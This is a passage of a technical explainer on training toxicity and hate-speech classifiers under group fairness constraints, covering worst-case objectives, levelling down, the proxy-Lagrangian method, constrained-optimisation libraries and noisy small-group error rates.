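The four groups are comments containing terms for sexuality, gender identity, religion and race. The list must also include the overall rates, because the groups together make up at most 13.3% of the dataset and the objective would otherwise ignore most of the comments. If the groups covered every comment without overlapping, the overall rates would be redundant, since each would be an average of the group rates and could not exceed the highest one.

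The objective must include both kinds of error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a classifier can bring the worst group's FPR to zero by never flagging anything. Under the tutorial's objective, that classifier scores 0.5 because its FNR is 1. A classifier that flags everything also scores 0.5, so any classifier with a lower score is better than these two useless ones.

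The tutorial switches to the worst-case objective because the capped models missed too many toxic comments. It warns that adding constraints on each group's FNR would probably overconstrain the model and produce a trivial solution, such as the same prediction for every comment. This risk applies to gap constraints but not to strict caps on both error rates, because a classifier that makes the same prediction for every comment can't meet those caps. Unlike caps, the worst-case objective can always be minimised and doesn't require choosing a tolerance in advance.

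Someone still has to choose the weights on the FPR and FNR. Only 9.7% of the comments in the dataset are toxic, so one percentage point of FPR represents about nine times as many comments as one point of FNR. If the overall rates are the worst ones, equal weights justify up to about nine more wrong flags to catch one more toxic comment. The tutorial suggests putting more weight on the FPR where wrong flags matter more.

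### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-served group worse off, without helping anyone else. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments in English and 10,000 in Danish, of which 1,000 in each language are toxic. Training can produce three classifiers, and the tolerance is 0.05 for both kinds of error.

| | Ordinary | Levelled down | Levelled up |
|---|---|---|---|
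| FNR, English | 10% | 32% | 10% |
| FNR, Danish | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| FPR, English | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| FPR, Danish | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Wrong decisions | 1,400 | 1,530 | 1,900 |
| Largest gap to an overall rate | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Meets the gap constraints | no | yes | yes |
| Worst-case objective | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.155 |

If training minimises the number of wrong decisions under the gap constraints, it produces the levelled-down classifier. English readers then see 220 more toxic comments than with the ordinary classifier, while Danish readers see as many as before. The levelled-up classifier protects Danish readers much better, but it wrongly flags 720 more comments.

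*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* explains why this choice is so common. Changing a decision reduces accuracy only slightly if the classifier was unsure about it, and every group has some comments near the threshold. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to change uncertain decisions in both groups, which helps one and harms the other. Closing it entirely by improving results for the worse-served group would require changing decisions that the classifier was more confident about. In an experiment on a standard income dataset, equalising recall with the Fairlearn toolkit raised it for women and lowered it for men.

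Levelling down also occurs outside the laboratory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) studied a system Meta built to meet the terms of a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences measured under the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for the opportunities the settlement was meant to share more fairly.

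Philosophers have long used such cases against the view that equality is valuable in itself. Most egalitarians who hold that view also care about welfare, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* accepts that levelling down can be justified when people compete for something scarce. Automatic moderation rarely involves such competition, since deleting an attack in English doesn't use up anything that Danish readers need. Competition does arise if human moderators review every flag, because time spent on English comments can't be spent on Danish ones.

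### Whether the worst-case objective prevents it

In the example, the worst-case objective selects the levelled-up classifier. Making the classifier worse for English readers can't improve the score, because the Danish FNR of 40% is still the highest.

Diana and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single kind of error. If some classifier has the same error rate $e$ in every group, then the classifier with the lowest possible worst-group rate has no group above $e$. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, their worst-group method produced a highest group error rate of about 0.325, with other groups as low as 0.295. A method that equalised the rates produced rates between 0.38 and 0.39, so every group had a higher error rate under equality. These results are on the training data, but both methods used the same type of classifier.

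The guarantee is weaker for an objective that adds two kinds of error. A classifier with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 30% in both languages would score 0.175, so minimising the objective would favour the levelled-up classifier in the table. Danish readers would see fewer attacks, but the classifier would wrongly flag 13% of harmless Danish comments instead of 5%.

Experiments that compare the two approaches directly have mixed results. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, trained models to rank items. On simulated data with three groups, a constraint on the gap made the groups more equal than the worst-case objective did, but gave all three lower accuracy. When they ranked Wikipedia comments by toxicity, however, the gap constraint gave slightly higher overall accuracy than the worst-case objective (0.96 compared with 0.94) and a smaller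 gap.

The worst-case objective also does not completely rule out levelling down. The ordinary and levelled-down classifiers in the table have the same score, so the objective does not favour the one that protects English readers better. With more than two groups, many classifiers can share the lowest worst-group error while treating the other groups very differently, as *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) notes. The paper proposes minimising the highest group error first, then the second highest, and so on.

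Levelling down can also show up in a measure that the objective leaves out. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a toxicity classifier with Group DRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and then checked its calibration, or how closely its scores match the actual chance that a comment is toxic. Ordinary training gave an average calibration error of 0.010 for comments that mention no identity and 0.087 for comments that mention white people. Group DRO almost closed this gap, but only by raising the errors to 0.118 and 0.135. Calibration worsened for seven of the eight identity groups.

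A practical compromise is to minimise the overall error while capping each group's error rates, as Diana and colleagues do in their second algorithm. Solving the worst-group problem first shows the lowest cap that a classifier can meet. On the site with English and Danish comments, caps of 20% on the FNR and 15% on the FPR would exclude both the ordinary and the levelled-down classifier.

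## Training when the constraints have no useful gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights by following gradients, but a limit on an error rate provides no useful gradient. Even with a smooth approximation of the limit, the usual method for constrained problems can oscillate without converging. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan designed a method that handles both problems, and Gencoglu used it to train his classifiers.

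### An error rate changes in jumps

For each weight, the training software calculates how a tiny change would affect the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for cross-entropy because any change in a score changes the loss a little.

An FPR responds differently. Let $z_j$ be the network's raw output for comment $j$, before the final step that turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A raw output above zero corresponds to a score above 0.5, so the classifier flags the comment. For $n$ harmless comments about a group $G$,

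$$\mathrm{FPR}_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_j > 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]$ is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 100 such comments and the classifier flags 12. A tiny change in the weights might move one raw output from 0.70 to 0.69, but the classifier still flags that comment and the FPR stays at exactly 12%. It changes only when an output crosses zero, and then it jumps by a whole percentage point. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Adding the violation to the loss as a heavily weighted penalty doesn't help, because a thousand times zero is still zero.

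The obvious remedy is to replace the count of flags with a function that has a usable gradient. A common choice is the hinge, $\max(0, 1+z_j)$, which is never smaller than the count. An unflagged comment with a raw output of −0.4 adds 0.6 to the hinge total but nothing to the count. A flagged comment with an output of 1.5 adds 2.5 instead of 1. Capping the hinge's average is therefore at least as strict as capping the FPR, and often far stricter.

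### A game that may never settle

The standard tool for constrained problems is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = g_0(\theta) + \lambda_1 g_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_m g_m(\theta).$$

Here $g_0$ is the ordinary loss, and each of the $m$ constraints has the form $g_i(\theta) \le 0$. For a gap limit of three percentage points, $g_i$ is $\mathrm{FPR}_G - \mathrm{FPR} - 0.03$. The multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ sets how heavily violations of constraint $i$ are penalised.

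Training then becomes a game in which one player chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise $\mathcal{L}$ and the other chooses the multipliers to maximise it. If the classifier violates a constraint, the second player raises that constraint's multiplier, which increases the first player's penalty for the violation. A solution is a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Such a pair exists under general conditions when the problem is convex, but neural networks make the problem non-convex, so it may not exist.

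Suppose training can reach only two good classifiers. Classifier A has a loss of 0.20 but exceeds the limit by 0.05, while classifier B has a loss of 0.30 and stays 0.05 below it. The Lagrangian is $0.20 + 0.05\lambda$ for A and $0.30 - 0.05\lambda$ for B. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the first player picks A, which violates the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the first player picks B, which satisfies the limit, so $\lambda$ falls. At $\lambda = 1$ the classifiers tie, but whichever one the first player picks, the second player can gain by changing $\lambda$ again.

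Randomising solves this. If the site picks A or B with equal probability for each decision, the average violation is zero and the average loss is 0.25. At $\lambda = 1$, neither player can improve on this. The mixture also has a lower loss than B, the only single classifier that meets the limit.

Oscillation occurs in real training too. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter and colleagues trained a small network on the COMPAS data and plotted its errors and constraint violations at every step. Both oscillated as accuracy and the constraints pulled the weights in different directions. This could mean that the game has no equilibrium, but gradient steps can also circle around an equilibrium that exists.

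### The proxy-Lagrangian

The new method uses the fact that only the weight player has to differentiate the constraints, which requires a smooth function. The multiplier player needs only the derivative of $\lambda_i g_i(\theta)$ with respect to $\lambda_i$, which is $g_i(\theta)$ itself, and the software can compute that by counting errors.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan therefore give the two players different functions:

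$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_\theta &= \lambda_1 g_0(\theta) + \lambda_2\,\tilde g_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_{m+1}\,\tilde g_m(\theta),\\
\mathcal{L}_\lambda &= \lambda_2\, g_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_{m+1}\, g_m(\theta).
\end{aligned}$$

The weight player minimises $\mathcal{L}_\theta$, in which $\tilde g_i$ is a proxy constraint, a smooth function that is never smaller than $g_i$. The multiplier player maximises $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$, which contains the exact rates. The $m+1$ multipliers are non-negative and sum to one, and $\lambda_1$ multiplies the ordinary loss. The proxies thus determine the direction in which the model's weights move, while the exact rates determine how strongly each constraint counts. Because the players optimise different functions, the game is not zero-sum, although Gencoglu describes it as one.

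Each round of training has four steps:

1. The software obtains the multipliers $\lambda$ from a square table of numbers $M$ with $m+1$ rows and columns. Every column of $M$ sums to one, and $\lambda$ is the set of multipliers that $M$ leaves unchanged, so that $M\lambda = \lambda$. At the start every entry is $1/(m+1)$.
2. On a batch of comments, it computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ with respect to the weights and counts the exact violations $g_1, \dots, g_m$.
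3. It moves the weights against the gradient: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\theta$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the step size. (The full algorithm also keeps the weights within a bounded set.)
4. It multiplies each entry $M_{ij}$ by $\exp(\eta_\lambda \Delta_i \lambda_j)$, where $\Delta = (0, g_1, \dots, g_m)$, and rescales the columns so that they sum to one again.

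A violated constraint has a positive $g_i$, so its row in $M$ grows and its multiplier rises in the next round. A constraint satisfied with slack has a negative $g_i$, so some of its weight shifts to the other constraints and the loss.

### One update by hand

Suppose a single constraint caps a group's FPR at 10%, and a batch contains five harmless comments about that group, with raw outputs of −3, −1.5, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.4. The classifier flags only the last one, so the FPR is 20% and $g_1 = 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.10$. The hinge values are 0, 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4, which average 0.52, so $\tilde g_1 = 0.52 - 0.10 = 0.42$.

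To keep the arithmetic short, suppose training adjusts only one weight $w$, which starts at zero and is added to the classifier's raw output for every comment that mentions the group. Raising $w$ slightly would increase three of the five hinge values by as much as $w$ rises, so the slope of $\tilde g_1$ is $3/5 = 0.6$. The slope of the exact FPR is zero. Suppose also that the slope of the ordinary loss is −0.2, because many comments about this group are toxic and a higher $w$ would catch more of them.

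Both multipliers start at 0.5. The gradient for $w$ is

$$0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.2,$$

and with a step size of 0.5 the weight falls from 0 to −0.10. In the multiplier update, both entries in the lower row of $M$ grow by the same factor. With $\eta_\lambda = 10$ it is $\exp(10 \times 0.10 \times 0.5) \approx 1.65$, which turns 0.5 into 0.824. Rescaling gives columns of 0.378 and 0.622, and these are the next multipliers.

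The table continues the calculation, with the same comments and the same slope for the loss.

| Round | Multiplier on the loss | Multiplier on the cap | $w$ | Exact FPR | Hinge average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 20% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.622 | −0.10 | 20% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.258 | 0.742 | −0.25 | 20% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.849 | −0.45 | 0% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.268 | 0.732 | −0.60 | 0% | 0.20 |

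In round 4 the last flagged comment drops below the threshold, so the cap holds and the multiplier on it falls in round 5. If both players had used the hinge, the multiplier would have kept rising, because the hinge average of 0.20 still exceeds 0.10 even though the classifier no longer flags any of the five comments.

### What the theorem guarantees

After $T$ rounds there are $T$ versions of the network. The theorem concerns a classifier $\bar\theta$ that picks one of them at random for each decision, with a probability proportional to the value of $\lambda_1$ in that round. This favours rounds in which the constraints had recently been holding. On average over the random choice,

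$$\mathbb{E}\,[g_0(\bar\theta)] \le \inf_{\theta:\, \tilde g_i(\theta)\le 0 \text{ for all } i} g_0(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon_\theta+\epsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_1}, \qquad \max_i\, \mathbb{E}\,[g_i(\bar\theta)] \le \frac{\epsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_1}.$$

The two $\epsilon$ terms measure how much better each player could have done. For the weight player, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the most that using a single fixed set of weights in every round could have improved the average result. The multiplier player's term, $\epsilon_\lambda$, is a stricter measure called "swap regret". It is the most that player could have gained from a fixed rule for moving weight between the multipliers, such as putting all the weight that was on the loss onto the FPR cap. The table $M$ is there to keep swap regret small. If $\epsilon_\lambda$ is 0.002 and $\bar\lambda_1$, the average of $\lambda_1$ over all rounds,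 is 0.4, the mixture exceeds each limit by at most half a percentage point on the training data.

The second inequality applies to the exact error rates, which is the method's main attraction. The first compares the mixture's loss with that of the best network that satisfies the smooth constraints, so it guarantees no lower loss than if both players had used the smooth constraints. Any improvement comes from the exact constraints being less strict, and only experiments can show how large it is.

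Both inequalities also become useless if $\bar\lambda_1$ is close to zero. The theorem rules this out when some network satisfies all the proxy constraints with a margin. A cap can meet this condition, since the hinge average is zero if every raw output is below −1. Two-sided gap limits like Gencoglu's can't meet it with hinges. The proxy for $\mathrm{FPR}_G - \mathrm{FPR}$ must overestimate the group's rate and underestimate the overall one, and the hinge-based underestimate is $\min(1, z_j)$. For any raw output, the overestimate exceeds the underestimate by at least 1. The proxies for $\mathrm{FPR}_G - \mathrm{FPR} \le \tau$ and $\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_G \le \tau$ therefore sum to at least 2, which can't be below $2\tau$. No network satisfies both, so the guarantee doesn't cover the result. A steeper proxy that levels off at both ends can avoid this problem.

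When the loss and the proxies are convex, both $\epsilon$ error terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. The bound on $\epsilon_\lambda$ also grows with $\sqrt{(m+1)\ln(m+1)}$, which is about 1.8 times as large for ten constraints as for four. This gives some theoretical support to Gencoglu's decision to rewrite ten constraints as four. For neural networks, the proof assumes a procedure that finds nearly the best weights for any given multipliers, and nobody has such a procedure.

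### From many models to a few

Storing thousands of networks to moderate comments would be absurd. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan show how to reduce the mixture to at most $m+1$ networks. Training saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals, and the software measures the loss and the exact violations of each one. It then looks for the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ that solve

$$\min_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, g_0(\theta^{(t)}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, g_i(\theta^{(t)}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } i,$$

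where $T$ is now the number of snapshots. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly, and if it has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. At a corner, at least $T$ of the constraints hold with equality. One of these is the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and at most $m$ are limits on error rates. So at least $T - m - 1$ of the probabilities are zero, which leaves at most $m+1$ snapshots in use. For $\epsilon$, the researchers suggest the smallest non-negative value at which a solution exists.

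In the earlier example, a third snapshot C with a loss of 0.22 and a violation of 0.01 would replace A. Using C five times in six and B once in six gives an average violation of zero and an average loss of 0.233, compared with 0.25 for the mix of A and B.

The reduced mixture can also outperform the full one, because it discards bad early snapshots. In a test on images of handwritten digits with four kinds of corruption, the linear program selected a single network out of 100. Its error rate on the worst kind of corruption was 1.67%, compared with 2.15% for the mixture of all 100.

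Even a mixture of only a few networks is awkward for moderation. The limits hold only on average across the networks, so an individual network may exceed them. Someone who posts the same harmless comment twice might see it deleted once and published once. Cotter and colleagues add that random decisions are harder to test and may feel less fair, even if they improve the fairness statistics.

### What people do in practice

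Practical training departs from the theory in three ways. It uses ordinary gradient steps for the weights, as though the problem were convex. It often replaces the table $M$ with a simpler rule,

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda\, g_i(\theta)),$$

and it usually keeps one snapshot instead of a mixture. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) use the simpler rule in *Balancing Act*, where they found that it added almost nothing to the cost of training. One pass through the network provides both the gradient for the weights and the counts for the multipliers.

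None of the guarantees covers this shortcut, but it seems to work about as well. Cotter and colleagues combined three training methods with four ways of getting a classifier from the snapshots, and compared the twelve variants on seven datasets, four of them from Google products. The simpler rule usually gave slightly smaller violations on test data than the table $M$, but slightly more errors. The exception was recognising searches for places on a map, where the table did better on both.

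The choice of snapshot made a clearer difference. On four of the seven datasets, the last snapshot was strictly worse on test data than the best one. The team ranked all the snapshots by loss and by worst constraint violation, then chose as best the one whose poorer rank was closest to first. A snapshot ranked fourth on loss and third on violation would therefore beat one ranked first and ninth. On COMPAS, this choice combined with the simpler rule gave a test error of 31.0% and met the constraints, while the unconstrained network had an error of 31.1% and exceeded them by 10.8 percentage points.

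Gencoglu instead trained each network for 75 passes through the data with Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, and kept the snapshot with the highest F1 score on validation data. The F1 score combines precision and recall but doesn't measure whether the constraints are met. If one snapshot met every limit and another missed them all but had a slightly higher F1 score, this rule would select the second.

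### The test on census data

The main evidence for using different functions for the two players comes from the UCI Adult dataset, a collection of American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan trained linear models on it with four constraints, which required the recall for women, men, Black people and white people to each be at least 95% of the overall recall. They saved 100 snapshots per run and tested the results on 16,281 people.

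| | Models used | Test error | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Smooth version for both players, all snapshots | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Smooth version for both players, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxies for the weight player only, all snapshots | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
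| Proxies for the weight player only, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

The last four columns give each group's recall as a percentage of the overall recall. When only the weight player used proxies, the reduced mixture raised the figure for Black people from 81.6% to 94.9% without increasing the error rate. When both players used the smooth proxies, training went well beyond what the constraints required, and the reduced mixture made about 210 more mistakes on the test set.

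The proxy method satisfied its constraints on the training data, with 95.0% for both women and Black people, but narrowly missed them on the test data. The smooth version satisfied them on both datasets because it was stricter than necessary, which left a margin for error. Cotter and colleagues advise developers to create such a margin deliberately by training with tighter constraints than they need.

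This result hasn't held up very well. When the larger team repeated the experiment with a different split of the data, the smooth version's reduced mixture had a test error of 14.4%, hardly more than the proxy method's 14.3%. The proxy method's reduced mixture exceeded the limit by 5.6 percentage points on the test data, just as the unconstrained model did, despite a much smaller violation in training. The simpler multiplier rule with the best snapshot met the limits with the same 14.3% error. Only 179 Black people in the test set earned more than $50,000, so some of these differences may be chance.

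### When smooth stand-ins fail

Using a smooth version of the rates for both players is simpler and still common. Its most predictable fault is that it makes the constraints too strict. One of the Google tasks was to decide whether two listings describe the same business, with a recall of at least 95% in each of 16 countries. The reduced mixture trained with the hinge for both players was wrong on 25.4% of the test cases, compared with 20.6% for the one trained with exact rates and the simpler multiplier rule. But its largest constraint violation was only 2.8 percentage points, compared with 7.5. Someone who cares more about meeting the constraints than about accuracy might reasonably prefer the hinge for this task.

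Other failures had no offsetting benefit. On a bank's marketing data, the last snapshot trained with the hinge gave the same prediction for everyone. On COMPAS, the last hinge snapshot exceeded the limit by 12.8 points on the training data, more than the 11.5 points for a model trained without constraints. Even the best hinge snapshot exceeded it by 8.0 points, while the best snapshot trained with exact rates and the simpler rule met it.

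Another kind of stand-in constrains average losses instead of error rates, requiring them to be similar in every group. But equal losses don't imply equal error rates. Suppose a classifier gives ten harmless comments about one group a score of 0.45 each. It flags none of them, and the average cross-entropy is 0.60. In another group, it gives eight harmless comments a score of 0.05 and two a score of 0.94. The average loss is again 0.60, but the false positive rate is 20%.

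Hashemizadeh and colleagues saw the consequences in pruning, which shrinks a network by removing most of its weights and can hurt some groups much more than others. They compared constraints on the groups' losses with constraints on each group's drop in accuracy. On the FairFace dataset of photographs, with 99% of the weights removed and no constraints, the drop in training accuracy differed by up to 3.9 percentage points between groups. Equalising the losses widened this difference to 8.8 points, while constraining the accuracy directly, with a proxy for the weight player only, narrowed it to 3.5.

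Loss constraints did help on another set of photographs, UTKFace, with groups defined by race and gender and 92.5% of the weights removed. On the training data, they cut the largest difference from 34.2 points to 11.1, and direct constraints cut it to 3.8. On test data, however, the difference was 8.8 points without constraints, 16.3 with loss constraints and 10.8 with direct ones. The team concludes that all the methods it tried can fail on unseen data, so constraining the exact rates solves only part of the problem.

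### The 2025 benchmark

Researchers have proposed many other algorithms for constrained training since 2018. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compares four of them on American census data. The main task was to predict, using a small network, whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people, so the benchmark doesn't test the proxy-Lagrangian. The researchers note that gradient methods can't directly handle limits on the rates themselves.

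Two of the algorithms use an augmented Lagrangian (ALM), which adds the squared violation to the usual multiplier term. One of these, SSL-ALM, also keeps each new set of weights close to a slowly moving average of earlier ones. The switching subgradient method has no multipliers. At each step, it checks the constraint on a batch, then updates the weights to reduce the loss if the constraint holds or the violation if it doesn't. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction that lowers the loss while satisfying an approximation of the constraints.

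The team ran each algorithm ten times and compared the results with ordinary gradient descent, with and without a fairness penalty. The table gives averages on test data. "Separation" measures how far the groups' recall and FPR are from the group average, so zero means equalized odds.

| | Separation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Gradient descent with a fairness penalty | 0.141 | 21.1% |
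| Stochastic Ghost | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| ALM | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.168 | 21.2% |

SSL-ALM offered the best compromise. Its separation was 30% lower than that of plain gradient descent, and its error rate was 1.4 percentage points higher. Stochastic Ghost's separation varied a great deal from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.059.

Kliachkin and colleagues found that the switching subgradient method satisfied the constraint on losses better than any other algorithm, but its separation was no better than that of plain gradient descent. They attribute its weak fairness results to settings that favoured the loss over the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it satisfied the constraint best. A simpler explanation is that the constraint limited the wrong quantity, since separation depends on error rates rather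 than losses.

In a second experiment, on data from Virginia with five groups defined by marital status, a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms. But the result depended heavily on the penalty weight, and finding a good weight took extra runs. The constrained algorithms, especially SSL-ALM, were less sensitive to their settings. The team also reviewed the theory and found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for the general problem, in which the software estimates both the loss and the inequality constraints from batches and neither is smooth or convex.

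### Software

In February 2020, Google released TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO), a library for the two-player method. Developers write the objective and constraints as Python expressions built from error rates, and the library converts them into the two-player game. Zaldivar (2020) warns in *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library* that this flexibility makes it easy to over-constrain the model. If a model is too simple, requiring both equal recall and equal FPRs may leave only solutions with very low accuracy.

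TFCO works only with TensorFlow, and machine-learning researchers have since moved towards PyTorch, a rival framework. *Cooper* (2025) gives this shift as the reason for writing a new library. Cooper offers several Lagrangian update rules that work with PyTorch's usual tools, and Hashemizadeh and colleagues used an earlier version for their experiments with proxy constraints. This makes it the most natural choice for repeating Gencoglu's method today. Anyone who prefers TFCO should first check that it runs with a current version of TensorFlow.

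*NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) introduced one alternative, a general solver for people without expertise in optimisation. It handles functions with kinks, such as the hinge, but a rate constraint still needs a smooth stand-in to provide a gradient. The benchmark's researchers released another package, described in *humancompatible.train* (2025), which adds one command, `dual_step()`, to the usual PyTorch training loop to update the multipliers. In a demonstration with five groups, they required each group's share of positive predictions to be within five percentage points of the overall share, and both algorithms they tried met this limit. They call the package a work in progress. Their survey of existing toolkits covers Cooper, GeoTorch and CHOP but not TFCO, and they note that CHOP is no longer actively maintained.

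## Measuring group error rates on small samples

Constrained training adjusts each multiplier according to an error rate that it usually measures on one small batch of comments at a time. In the Wikipedia data that TensorFlow's tutorial uses, 1.3% of the comments contain a term for sexuality, and 63% of those are harmless. A batch of 128 comments therefore includes, on average, 1.7 comments with such a term, of which about one is harmless.

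When a batch contains only one harmless comment about sexuality, the measured false positive rate is either 0 or 100%, while the tutorial's cap is 2%. About 35% of batches contain no such comment, so the rate is undefined for them. The tutorial warns that small groups make the gradients noisy and training slow to converge.

### Two streams of comments

The tutorial's remedy is to draw two batches at every step. The first comes from all the comments and provides the loss. The second comes only from comments that mention at least one of the four topics (sexuality, gender identity, religion and race) and provides the constraints. If no comment mentions two topics, the expected number of comments about sexuality in the second batch is

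$$128 \times \frac{1.30}{1.30+5.34+1.87+4.82} \approx 12,$$

of which about eight are harmless.

Eight comments are still far too few to check a 2% cap in a single step. If the true FPR is exactly 2%, the classifier flags none of the eight in 85% of batches, and in the rest the measured FPR is at least 12.5%. But the measurements average 2% over many batches, so most of the noise cancels out if each multiplier moves slowly.

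The second stream also reuses its comments more often, which gives the network more opportunity to memorise them. The tutorial trains for 747 steps, enough for one pass through the whole dataset, but in that time the second stream passes through the group comments at least seven times.

If every comment belongs to a group, as in Gencoglu's dataset of tweets in five languages, a stream of group comments doesn't help because it has the same mix as the ordinary stream. Drawing equal numbers of tweets from each language would work better. A batch of 128 would then contain about 26 Portuguese tweets, five of them hateful, whereas an ordinary batch averages 0.5 hateful Portuguese tweets. The overall FNR would still have to come from the ordinary stream, since drawing equal numbers distorts it. Gencoglu also describes two streams, but the second selects group members from the same batch, so it doesn't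 increase their number.

### The highest of several noisy rates

Averaging over many batches cancels the noise in one group's error rate, but not the noise in the highest of several groups' rates. Suppose a classifier has a true false negative rate (FNR) of 0.30 in each of five groups. The table gives the averages of the highest and lowest measured rates.

| Toxic comments per group | Highest measured FNR | Lowest measured FNR |
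|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The maximum always comes from a group that happened to do badly in the sample. In general, if $\hat r_i$ is the measured rate of group $i$ and $r_i$ its true rate, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_i \hat r_i\bigr] \ge \max_i r_i.$$

This is a problem for the worst-group constraints. With ten toxic comments per group and a tolerance of 0.10, the highest measured rate is on average 0.17 above the overall rate, even though the groups' true error rates are equal. The multiplier then keeps rising to correct an inequality that doesn't exist. The original version with $2N$ constraints avoids this if each constraint is one-sided, because each group's measured gap equals its true gap on average. Gencoglu's rewriting leaves fewer multipliers to adjust but makes the violations harder to measure.

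The noise also depends on the error rate. A rate $r$ measured on $n$ comments has a standard error of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, which is largest at $r = 0.5$ and falls to zero at $r = 0$ and $r = 1$. Noisy worst-group constraints may therefore push training towards classifiers that flag very few comments or nearly all of them.

Audits of finished classifiers have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual summaries of inequality between groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates and the average absolute deviation, all overstate the inequality when groups are small. FNED and FPED also overstate it because they add up absolute deviations. The researchers warn that an exaggerated measurement could lead developers to retrain a model under constraints and needlessly make it worse for every group.

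They recommend using the variance of the group rates, because its bias has a simple formula. If $V$ is the variance of the true rates and $\sigma_i^2$ is the sampling variance of group $i$'s measured rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat r_i - \bar r)^2\right] = V + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the measured rates. Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. Suppose five groups have 50 toxic comments each and measured FNRs of 0.20, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.40. The variance is 0.0058, but sampling noise accounts for about 0.0042 of it. The corrected standard deviation is 4.0 percentage points instead of 7.6.

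Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds noise of its own, so Lum and colleagues add a second correction to account for it. On the Adult census data, differences between groups were statistically significant with the uncorrected measures but not after correction.

### Why constraints fail on new comments

A constraint that holds exactly on the training data may fail on new comments. Satisfying a constraint more strictly than necessary usually increases the loss, so training tends to end with the error rate right at the limit. On a new sample, chance alone would then push the rate over the limit about half the time.

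Overfitting makes constraint violations more likely. A network can lower a group's FPR in training by memorising which of the group's comments are harmless, which doesn't help with comments it hasn't seen. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect using networks that were deliberately too complex for the data.

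In one experiment on the COMPAS data, each group's recall could be at most five percentage points above the overall recall. A network trained without constraints exceeded this limit by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 points on the test data. It had memorised many of the training labels, so it classified those examples correctly in every group. This left almost no violation for constraints on the same training data to correct, and a network trained with them still exceeded the limit by 3.8 points on the test data.

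### Separate data for the multipliers

One remedy is to split the data between the two players of the training game. The weight player minimises its function on a training set, while the multiplier player counts violations on a separate validation set. If the network memorises a group's training comments, the smooth constraint looks satisfied on them, but it is still violated on the validation set, so its multiplier keeps rising.

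The multipliers can also overfit the validation set, but far less than a network's weights could, because there are only a handful of them, compared with thousands or millions of weights. Cotter and colleagues compare fitting the multipliers on validation data to choosing a network's settings that way, which is already normal practice.

Their guarantee concerns the same kind of random mixture of networks as the proxy-Lagrangian's theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

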